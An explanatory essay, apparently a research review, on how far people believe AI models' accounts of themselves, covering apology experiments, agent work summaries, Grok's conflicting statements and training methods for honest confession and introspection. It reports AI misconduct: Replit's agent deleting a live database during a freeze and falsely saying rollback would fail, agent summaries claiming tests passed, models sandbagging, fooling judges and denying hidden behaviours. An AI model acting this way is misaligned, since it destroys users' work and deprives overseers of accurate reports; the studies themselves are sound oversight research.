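Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes problem-solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist. In the third, it seems to have the wrong time for her reservation, and she wonders about the time zone. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. Each apology either just said "I'm sorry", expressed sympathy, or explained the mistake.

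Overall, people preferred the apologies with explanations, but the two that mentioned training data did not do especially well. For the career advice, the chatbot blamed stereotypes "present in my training set". People liked this explanation less than the sympathetic apology and did not significantly prefer it to "I'm sorry". For the invented article, the chatbot explained that it relied on patterns in its training data without checking facts in real time. People slightly preferred this to "I'm sorry", but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

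Only the time zone explanation clearly beat both alternatives. It gave a specific cause, whereas training data could be blamed for almost any mistake. It also matched what Alice already suspected, which may have made it more satisfying.

About half the reasons participants gave for choosing an explanation were that they liked having one. One participant wanted to know why the error had happened instead of being "left in the dark". Participants said 12 percent of the time when they rejected an explanation that it was an excuse or an attempt to shift blame, and 7 percent of the time that it made the chatbot less credible.

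These results show which apology people liked, not which they believed. The researchers wrote all the apologies themselves, so no model had traced the career advice to its training data. A participant who felt less "in the dark" had learned only what the researchers thought a chatbot might plausibly say.

Sen and Lee's experiment comes closer to measuring trust in a chatbot that admits a mistake. After some small talk, a chatbot called Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected the claim for some participants, while a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected it for others.

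All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount. But people who saw Drew correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether the correction restored trust or prevented some of the loss.

It is sensible to trust a source more if it finds and fixes its own mistakes. But the researchers had planned both the false claim and the correction, so the chatbot, Drew, had not found a mistake. Participants couldn't know this, and some drew wider conclusions. One wrote that Drew's willingness to correct itself made it seem more honest. Another wrote that the correction "tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The experiment involved no such learning, so this participant had formed a false belief about how the chatbot worked,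 even though the correction was accurate.

A chatbot's admission of bias could mislead a user, who may feel that questioning has finally drawn out the truth. The questioning might just as easily have produced an admission of the opposite bias.

### Users rarely find out that a self-report was wrong

People learn whom to trust partly by catching mistakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, the user finds it closed and will probably check next time. If it tells a novelist that her book was not in its training data, she may never learn whether this is true unless the developer publishes the data or someone gets the model to reproduce her book.

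In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, users who asked a text-only chatbot for a picture didn't ask again in another conversation, but some users kept expecting it to read web pages, perhaps because it had given them invented summaries. Most self-reports are more like those summaries than like the missing picture, because a false self-report looks the same as a true one.

Telling people whether a model's answer was right doesn't show them whether its explanation was true, because a model can give a false reason for a correct prediction or the true reason for a wrong one. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants found out after every choice whether it was correct. They could therefore learn how often GPT-4o was right about students, but not whether a student's absences had influenced its prediction.

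Sources can make users less likely to accept wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta's wrong answers came without explanations, adding source links cut agreement from 78 to 68 percent. Even then, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. A model's self-report may have no useful source to link to. A company's web page can confirm a model's name, but no web page describes why the model gave a particular answer.

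When users can confirm some of a model's self-reports, they may also become too trusting of the ones they can't check. In a company's own app, a chatbot usually gets its name and maker right. A user who notices this could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it also knows which books it was trained on. This is a guess about how people generalise. An experiment could test it by letting some users check a few easy self-reports before they see one they can't check.

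### The experiments closest to self-reports

Three other studies are more directly relevant because their participants read text presented as a model's explanation of its own reasoning. The results are mixed on how easily people are misled.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions came with various kinds of explanation, including some in which the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasoning. When people rated each response separately, the kind of explanation didn't significantly affect how much they trusted the assistant. When they compared several responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones.

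This is good evidence that people can sometimes notice a poor explanation when they have a better one to compare it with, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a false one. Nobody had checked whether the ordinary explanations were true, and a model trying to give a false reason may just produce a worse argument. In everyday use, people mostly see one explanation at a time, so they usually have nothing to compare it with.

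In the same study, one response claimed that the assistant had thought carefully about its suggestion but gave no reasons. People ranked this response below even those with deliberately false explanations, and some said the phrase "thought long and deeply" made the assistant less trustworthy.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) explained predictions that had no reasoning behind them. Eighty people guessed whether old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then saw predictions from a supposed AI. In fact, a program had set the predictions to be right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the song's lyrics.

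People who saw these invented reasons followed the predictions less often and were more critical of the AI's performance, but they reported more trust in it. Both results are uncertain. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire about trust. The group that saw reasons also happened to guess better before seeing any predictions, so they needed advice less. Some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about, and this may have made attentive readers suspicious. Still, the results suggest that people who say they trust a system don't necessarily follow its advice.

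Hong and Roth measured what people expected a model to do, which is probably the closest measure of belief in its explanations. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how it would answer a related question, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made people feel that they understood GPT-4 much better but barely improved their predictions of it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model, but the gain is only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance.

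Participants' comments suggest why the benefit was uneven. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the next question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free school lunches to some students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly took it as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

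The table shows how directly each of the ten experiments bears on self-reports.

| Experiment | What the AI's text was about | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Why a quiz answer was right | Whether the answer was right |
| Danry and colleagues | Why a statement was true or false | Whether the statement was true |
| Palta and colleagues | Why an answer was plausible or implausible | How plausible the answer was |
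| Kim and colleagues | Why a factual answer was right | The right answer, and the quality of the response |
| Marusich and colleagues | Why the model made a prediction | Whether to follow the prediction |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Why the chatbot made a mistake | Which apology they preferred |
| Sen and Lee | An error in the chatbot's earlier claim | The claim, and how trustworthy the chatbot was |
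| Sharma and colleagues | How the model chose a headline | How much they trusted the assistant |
| Spillner and colleagues | Why the AI picked a winner or loser | Their own guess, and how much they trusted the AI |
| Hong and Roth | Why the model gave an answer | What the model would answer next |

None of these experiments measured how strongly people believed a model's specific claims about its training, biases or memory. Researchers could easily test this by showing people a chatbot's statement that it had no access to their earlier chats, asking how likely they thought it was to be true, and comparing the answers for true and false statements. Until they do, the best-supported conclusion is that explanations make people more confident in a model and more willing to follow it, and that belief in self-reports probably works in a similar way.

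### Why people might believe a machine's denial of bias

Some research on people seems to suggest that users would doubt what models say about themselves. In Pronin and Kugler's experiment, observers heard recordings of people searching their thoughts for bias and finding none, but were not persuaded that those people were unbiased. It would be odd if the same observers believed a chatbot that reported the same thing.

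Users might not believe what models say about themselves. Several people in the apology experiment were suspicious of the chatbot's account of its own bias, and participants in the headline experiment distrusted the claim to have thought deeply. People may well be more sceptical when a chatbot clears itself of blame than when it explains an ordinary answer.

If users do believe what models say about themselves, one reason could be that they have little other evidence. People usually judge whether someone else is biased by what that person does. A manager's colleagues may have seen whom she promoted over ten years, but a chatbot user has usually seen only a few answers and can't tell how the chatbot would have treated someone else. The headline experiment fits this explanation, since people noticed differences between responses only when they could compare them.

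Another possibility is that people don't think of a chatbot's statements about itself as introspection. In the apology experiment, two thirds of those who explained their views on chatbots' abilities described them in mechanical terms, such as programs that process information. This view may not make people more skeptical, because they are used to machines that report on themselves correctly. A printer's ink reading comes from a sensor or a counter, and a phone's settings page lists the settings the phone actually uses. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as this kind of machine might trust its self-reports more than a person's, because a machine has no reputation to protect.

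Users could trust a chatbot too much either because they see it as a person who remembers making a decision or because they see it as a machine that can look the decision up.

Finally, chatbots often admit to bias instead of denying it. The people in the recordings were defending themselves, which gives a listener an obvious reason to doubt them. A chatbot that says "I may reflect biases in my training data" seems to be speaking against its own interest, so a user who doubts people's claims to be fair could still believe it. Theாstatement is also easy to believe because it is true of most language models. But the user can't tell from it whether the model has just marked down an applicant because of her name.

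Researchers could test these explanations by showing people the same denial of bias and attributing it to a manager, a chatbot, or a program that prints a log of its decisions. Half of each group would also see 50 past decisions that favoured men. If people trust the chatbot only because they lack evidence about its behaviour, seeing the decisions should make them as sceptical of it as they are of the manager. If they think the chatbot is reading from a log, they should treat it more like the program, and may keep believing it even after seeing the decisions.

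## How belief in self-reports changes oversight

Much of oversight consists of deciding whether to investigate further. Suppose a hiring manager asks a chatbot whether it is biased against women, and it answers no. If she thinks a biased model would probably have admitted it, she may start using the chatbot to rank applicants. If she thinks almost any model would have said no, she will first test it on applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

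### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the credence a person should have after receiving a piece of evidence. For a denial of bias, the rule works out as:

credence that the model is biased = biased models that deny it ÷ all models that deny it

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are biased against women, and that 90 percent of the biased models and 95 percent of the unbiased ones deny being biased. The second row of the table is for a manager who wrongly assumes that only 10 percent of biased models would deny it.

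| | Biased models that deny it | Unbiased models that deny it | Credence in bias after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 270 of 300 | 665 of 700 | 270 ÷ 935 ≈ 29% |
| Manager's assumption | 30 of 300 | 665 of 700 | 30 ÷ 695 ≈ 4% |

The model's denial should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that it is biased only from 30 to about 29 percent, because biased and unbiased models both nearly always deny being biased. Because of her mistaken assumption, she lowers it to about 4 percent. If she tests only models that she thinks have at least a 10 percent chance of being biased, she won't test this one. If every manager made the same mistake, 270 of the 300 biased models would go untested.

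How informative an answer is depends on how much more often one group gives it than the other. Here the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and at a ratio of exactly 1 the denial would carry no information. Some self-reports are far more informative. A chatbot in a company's own app would rarely name that company as its maker if this were false, so a user can reasonably believe it.

The same rule applies to confessions. Suppose the manager types "Admit it, you're biased against women", and 95 percent of biased models and 90 percent of unbiased ones confess. Out of 1,000 models, 300 of them biased, 285 biased and 630 unbiased models would confess, so a confession should raise her estimate of the chance that a model is biased from 30 percent to only about 31 percent. If she assumes that just 5 percent of unbiased models would confess, her estimate will rise to 89 percent. She might then reject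 a fair model in favour of a worse one that she happened to question more politely.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives a real example of a leading question. A user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, and Gemini described a tall, lean man. When the user asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man, Gemini replied that it was "a subconscious bias on my part". The user could see that the surgeon was a man, but one story can't establish a pattern, and the user's question had already suggested the explanation.

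### The database that Replit's agent said was gone

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit that builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion, said it had panicked, and told him that rolling back to an earlier version would not work.

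The last claim was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start documentation stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. The table lists the agent's claims separately because they turned out very differently.

| The agent's claim | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the data | The database itself | True, as Replit's chief executive confirmed |
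| It had destroyed months of work | The history of the project | Doubtful, since The Stack describes the project as swiftly created |
| It had panicked | Nothing that Lemkin could inspect | Unknown |
| A rollback would not work | Replit's documentation, or a rollback | False |

Lemkin had some reason to believe the agent about the rollback. It had just truthfully admitted something much more embarrassing, and testing its claim by trying a rollback would have risked discarding all later work. But the admission was poor evidence that the agent knew how Replit's backups worked. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that next time he would challenge such a claim. Confabulation is at least as likely an explanation as lying, but outsiders can't tell which it was because he did not publish his exact prompts.

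The agent's confession also placed the blame unhelpfully, calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", which encourages readers to ask why the agent misbehaved. Someone satisfied with that apology might never have asked why the agent could reach the live database at all. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes to the product, including automatic separation of the development database from the live one. With that separation, a careless agent would have damaged only a test copy.

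### Quoting Grok in place of xAI

Journalists face a similar problem when a company doesn't answer their questions but its chatbot does. When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok gave contradictory explanations. In separate replies, it attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts" and to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and in a third it denied that there had been any suspension, as Gizmodo reported.

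Grok generated a more detailed explanation for a reporter from the news agency AFP. According to this output, a July update had loosened Grok's filters, and its blunter answers about Gaza had then "triggered flags for 'hate speech'". The output also included the sentence "Musk and xAI are censoring me." AFP's article, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), described Grok as having "lashed out" at its owner, presenting one of several incompatible outputs as a position that Grok held.

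The article did give readers reasons to doubt Grok's explanations. It reported that they conflicted and that Elon Musk had said Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk was probably right, but he explained very little himself by calling the suspension "just a dumb error". The public still didn't know what had happened, and readers can easily miss that in a story about a chatbot's quarrel with its owner.

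The confusion was worse in January 2026, after Grok had produced a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) describes how a user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note", and several news organisations reported the result as an apology or as news that Grok was fixing its safeguards. Another user asked for a defiant non-apology, and Grok wrote one that called the image "just pixels", which the news organisations could just as easily have reported.

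xAI itself had said almost nothing. On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that the company had been silent for days. Its only response to reporters was an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Meanwhile Newsweek's headline had Grok apologising, and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem.

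Reporters could check the apology's claim that Grok had posted such an image, but only xAI could confirm the claim that it was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Several days later, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. Readers who believed that Grok was fixing the problem would have had less reason to demand that xAI fix it.

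Magnus and colleagues explain why Grok was a bad substitute for a spokesperson. A full apology comes from someone with the standing to accept blame, and it commits that person to reform. Grok could write the words of an apology, but it could not change its safeguards or answer to a regulator. Techdirt notes that Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, so the error could be at least partly corrected.

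### Agents' reports on their own work

People who supervise AI agents often rely on the agents' self-reports. A programmer, for example, gives an agent a task, does something else, and comes back to a summary of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with logs from a collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. The surrounding software, not the agent, records each action in these logs.

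On average, a summary mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. This low share is less alarming given that the typical session had 59 actions, the typical summary had only four claims, and nobody wants to read about every file an agent opened. It is more worrying that the share of actions left out was almost no help in predicting whether the programmer would later change or remove the agent's code. Summaries of sessions where that happened omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

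Some summaries also contained claims that the log did not support. One stated "All tests pass", but the agent had only read files and searched the text of the tests. Another stated that the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command that would do this.

The study can't show how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check the claims against the logs, and it marked 35.3 percent as unsupported. They then checked 99 claims by hand and found that the model was much too lenient. It accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected, and rejected only seven that the coder accepted, so they draw no conclusion from the 35.3 percent. The failed check is still relevant to anyone who plans to use one model to check another's summary.

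The researchers also tested whether summaries drift back towards what the agent had planned to do. They sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

drift = share of the summary's steps found, in order, in the plan − share found, in order, in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then stops, but its summary says it edited the file and ran the tests. Both steps in the summary are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the summary fits the plan better than what happened.

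The median drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, so summaries were not generally biased toward the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. If this is right, summaries are least reliable when an agent has done something the supervisor did not expect, which is when the supervisor most needs them.

Part of that correlation may come from how the researchers measured it. A log that lacks a type of action will match both the plan and the summary badly, which raises both numbers. The six action types are also crude. Searching through test files and running the tests can both count as running a command, so this measure could miss the false claim that all tests had passed.

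Users notice some false reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents mishandling a task. In 679 of these, or 10.3 percent, the agent had misstated its own actions. One agent reported updating 15 files when one of them had not changed. The 10.3 percent is a share of users' complaints, not of all agents' reports, and it leaves out every false report that the user believed.

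Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who each rated five kinds of failure. Respondents rated misstated actions as more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. Across all 23 kinds, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, or they may be judging only from the cases they caught.

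Agents can wrongly deny an ability as well as wrongly claim a success. One Reddit user described an agent that said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. Survey respondents rated mistakes about an agent's tools as the least serious kind, at 1.83 out of 5. But Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback wasn't possible, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing it.

### What blanket distrust would miss

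Users could respond to cases like these by ignoring everything a model says about itself. One survey participant came close to this, and now always reviews an agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. That works well when the changes are easy to inspect, but checking everything can cancel the benefit of delegating. Another user complained on Reddit that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the work.

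More seriously, ignoring self-reports means missing the true ones that reveal faults nobody was looking for. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and asked it to share its instructions. Its answer named Musk as a notable contender and revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources" stating that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Euronews, 2025).

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed it after users pointed it out, and Euronews found evidence that it was gone. A user who had dismissed Grok's answer as a hallucination would have missed an instruction that shielded the chatbot's owner from criticism.

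Grok was well placed to answer correctly this time, because hidden instructions are part of the text a model reads. Users could also check its answer, since xAI left those instructions open to review. Neither was true of its answers about the August suspension.

### Can weak evidence still be a good lead?

A self-report can be too weak to prove anything and still justify a closer look. To take another illustrative example, suppose a chatbot behaves oddly in 1,000 cases, and a secret instruction is the cause in 20 of them. When asked, the chatbot blames an instruction in half of those 20 cases and in 5 percent of the other 980. It then blames an instruction 59 times and is right 10 times:

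10 ÷ (10 + 49) ≈ 17%

A newspaper that printed every such claim as fact would be wrong about five times out of six. But the claim raises the probability from 2 to 17 percent, which is easily enough to justify reading the published instructions or asking the company.

The best real-world test came in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, cartoons and other unrelated subjects. One Wednesday that month, Grok told users that it "was instructed" to address the topic, and CNBC got similar answers from several accounts. By the next morning, Grok was telling CNBC that it had not been programmed to promote such ideas. That evening, xAI announced that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

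Grok's answer on Wednesday was therefore right on the main point. Its denial on Thursday was misleading about the day before, though it may have been accurate about its current instructions if xAI had removed the change by then. A reporter who asked on both days and trusted the later answer would have dropped a true story.

Grok's explanation of its odd behaviour was accurate, but it may have been an inference that any reader of the news could have made. Its answers to CNBC cited posts on X and news reports about the behaviour, and concluded that these suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". One of CNBC's questions had also asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss the subject.

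The computer scientist Jen Golbeck reached the same conclusion without relying on Grok's explanation. She sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that chatbot answers normally vary but these kept making nearly identical points, so someone had probably hard-coded them. Her evidence was better than Grok's statement, and it still held on Thursday after Grok changed its answer.

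Grok's account helped reporters ask more specific questions. In *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Nolan and Smith (2025) quote Grok's claim that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the genocide narrative as real. They then asked Musk and xAI who had the authority to give such a direction. This was a better question than why Grok was acting strangely, because the answer would identify who was responsible.

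xAI didn't answer it directly. It announced that it would publish Grok's instructions, add checks on changes to them and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. But it did not disclose exactly what the change was or who had made it, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The wording that Grok attributed to its instructions is therefore still unconfirmed. The public outcry over Grok's posts might well have produced the same reforms if nobody had asked Grok for an explanation.

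The May case gives only modest support for using self-reports as leads, because Grok's behaviour alone was enough to start an investigation. The February case gives stronger support, because users asked for the instructions and got a phrase they could compare with a record. The explanations of the August suspension were nearly useless even as leads, because they differed and no publicly available record could show which, if any, was right.

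## Ways to check self-reports and train more accurate ones

When Grok revealed an instruction about Elon Musk in February 2025, a co-founder of xAI confirmed that it was real. Most self-reports are never confirmed this way, but users can often find or produce their own evidence. Developers and researchers have begun training models to report on themselves more accurately, with good results on some kinds of questions and poor results on others.

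### Checks that an ordinary user can make

Users can check claims about training or data use against the developer's current documentation. They can check claims about memory by looking at the account settings and the list of saved notes, or by trying a new chat.

Asking a question again in a new chat can reveal that the first answer was a response to pressure from the user. The user should first turn memory off, so that notes from the earlier argument don't enter the new context window, and should word the question neutrally. Users can also try opposite accusations in separate chats. If a chatbot confesses to bias against women in one and against men in the other, neither confession is good evidence of bias. Even if answers are consistent across chats, they are only weak evidence that a self-report is accurate.

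### How many trials a paired prompt needs

A user can find out what influences a model's answers by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the results. For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers, so the names had misled it.

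Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but it can easily explain a smaller one. If a model says yes about half the time, two rules of thumb apply:

gap that chance rarely exceeds ≈ 1.4 ÷ √(trials per version)

real gap that the check will probably find ≈ 2 ÷ √(trials per version)

"Rarely" here means about 5 percent of the time, and "probably" means about 80 percent of the time.

| Trials per version | Gap that chance rarely exceeds | Real gap that the check will probably find |
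|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

Suppose a hiring manager submits the same application to a chatbot under the names David and Sarah, using a new chat each time, and asks whether to shortlist the applicant. After 25 trials of each name, the chatbot has said yes to David 17 times and to Sarah 13 times. The gap is 16 percentage points, well below the 28 needed to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the manager has learned very little. If 400 trials of each name produced 272 and 208 yeses, the gap would still be 16 points, but it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

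Few managers will run 800 chats by hand, though a journalist or developer could do it with a short program. The result would apply only to that application, so supporting a general claim about bias would require testing many different applications. Testing many traits also creates false alarms. If the manager compared 20 traits that made no difference, at least one would probably exceed the margin by chance.

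Models can also react to changes that shouldn't matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and criticises tests that ignore this. The manager could therefore also compare David with Michael. If the gap between them is as large as the gap between David and Sarah, she has no good evidence of bias against women.

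Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of check. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When it changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

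They also tested whether tools that read a model's activations could replace these reruns, but the tools did not help another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, a user who wants to know whether a name mattered is better off changing it and running the prompt again.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit their own misconduct. After answering, the model is instructed to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists what its answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model can therefore earn both rewards by cheating on a task and then admitting it.

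The judge doesn't know for certain what the model did, so a model might earn the reward by lying. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually earn more reward because an admission is easy to support with evidence. Suppose the judge accepts 50 percent of false denials and 90 percent of true admissions. If each accepted confession earns a reward of 1, lying averages 0.5 and admitting the truth averages 0.9.

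An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the judge by adding labels like "(12)" to sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

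OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, which differed from its training tasks. On average, it broke the instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases, a total that includes cases in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. In 1,000 cases, there would be 44 missing confessions, which is about 9 percent of the misbehaviour if the model misbehaved in 500 cases, but 44 percent if it misbehaved in only 100.

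Most of the missing confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This limits what confessions can reveal about bias, since a model can't confess that an applicant's name affected its ranking if it can't detect the effect. Barak and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave a monitoring system either a model's confessions or its written reasoning. The monitor was often worse at identifying whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer when it had the confessions.

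The trained model also seemed to get worse at confessing to sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A score above 50 percent on this test would have stopped the model's deployment. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Similarly, people can know what they chose but not why, although the model may have known its reason and left it out.

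A confessing model can draw on activations from when it wrote the answer, but it is also unclear whether it does so or just reads the answer as an outsider would. Barak and colleagues suggested testing whether models confess more accurately to their own misconduct than to misconduct in another model's transcript, but they had not yet done so.

### Teaching models to describe what they have learned

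Researchers can be more certain whether a model's self-report is accurate if they create the fault themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when instructed to conceal them.

Such training could also affect a model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

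In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made each version describe the behaviour it had learned.

The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained in quite different ways. One collection contains 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. With the adapter, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least once. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool.

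False alarms are the main weakness. With the adapter, two models that were sandbagging reported something like it in 33.0 percent of their answers, but models with other hidden behaviours did so in 15.8 percent of theirs. If 10 of 100 models were sandbagging and an investigator asked each model once, about 3 of the 10 would report it, along with about 14 of the other 90. Most of these reports would be false, though each would still be a reason to investigate the model.

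The adapter also worked less well on behaviour that was already in the model the researchers trained it on. In one comparison, models described such behaviour in 8 to 10 percent of answers, but described the same behaviour in 22 to 26 percent when it came from later fine-tuning. The ordinary biases that users ask a chatbot about are probably closer to behaviour that was already in the model.

Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which would make the description out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this problem. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to say whether its answer would change if they removed something from the prompt, such as a hint. They took the correct answers for this training from the original model's behaviour. They also penalised the model for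 changing its ordinary answers, but its behaviour still drifted a little.

When the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's reports matched its new behaviour 63 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the task, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old behaviour better. Changes to the activations that shifted the model's answers also tended to shift its reports. This resembles the shared causes that Atkinson and colleagues found, and suggests that the reports were grounded.

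But a user would still have to know which part of the prompt to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of many kinds of prompt edit, with a yes-or-no question about each. The models became better at predicting the effects of edits to prompts from a new source, and improved on hint tests they hadn't been trained on. An explanation in a model's own words could reveal a cause that the user hadn't thought of, but training models to give such explanations produced weaker and more mixed results.

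### Training models to report their internal states

Other researchers have trained models to report on their own internal states in tasks where a computer can check every answer exactly. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) gave models ten numbered sentences, disturbed the models' activations during one of them, and trained the models to identify that sentence. The smallest model, Llama 1B, improved from 9.6 to 60.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

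The researchers also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger disturbance, a question they had not trained the models to answer. Llama 1B's average score rose from 30.2 percent to at most 52.2 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent. Some of the skill probably carried over, as Hahami and colleagues say, because in its best setting Llama 1B went from getting about half the answers right before training to getting all of them right. Larger models gained less on average and remained below 50 percent.

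Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in ordinary use. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Many models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. One question was which expert the model had ranked highest for a given token. The training software recorded the model's choice and scored the report against it, so the correct answers stayed up to date as the model changed.

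The table shows results for the main model. The middle column gives the score from always choosing the most common answer for the same token and question.

| Question about a token | Most common answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert did the model rank highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| How uncertain was its prediction of the next token? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did its prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
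| What share of the experts' combined weight went to the top one? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned the first two fairly well and the last two hardly at all. Its skill at reporting experts carried over to other positions in a conversation and to questions about tokens in its earlier self-reports. Measures of general honesty and truthfulness were broadly unchanged.

Geiping also tested whether the reports were grounded, using cases where two experts were almost tied. In these cases, tiny rounding differences could change the winner without changing the text. The model usually named one of the two experts, but its choice between them was no better than chance, so its reports did not track the smallest changes in its internal state.

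### Warnings and rules about self-description

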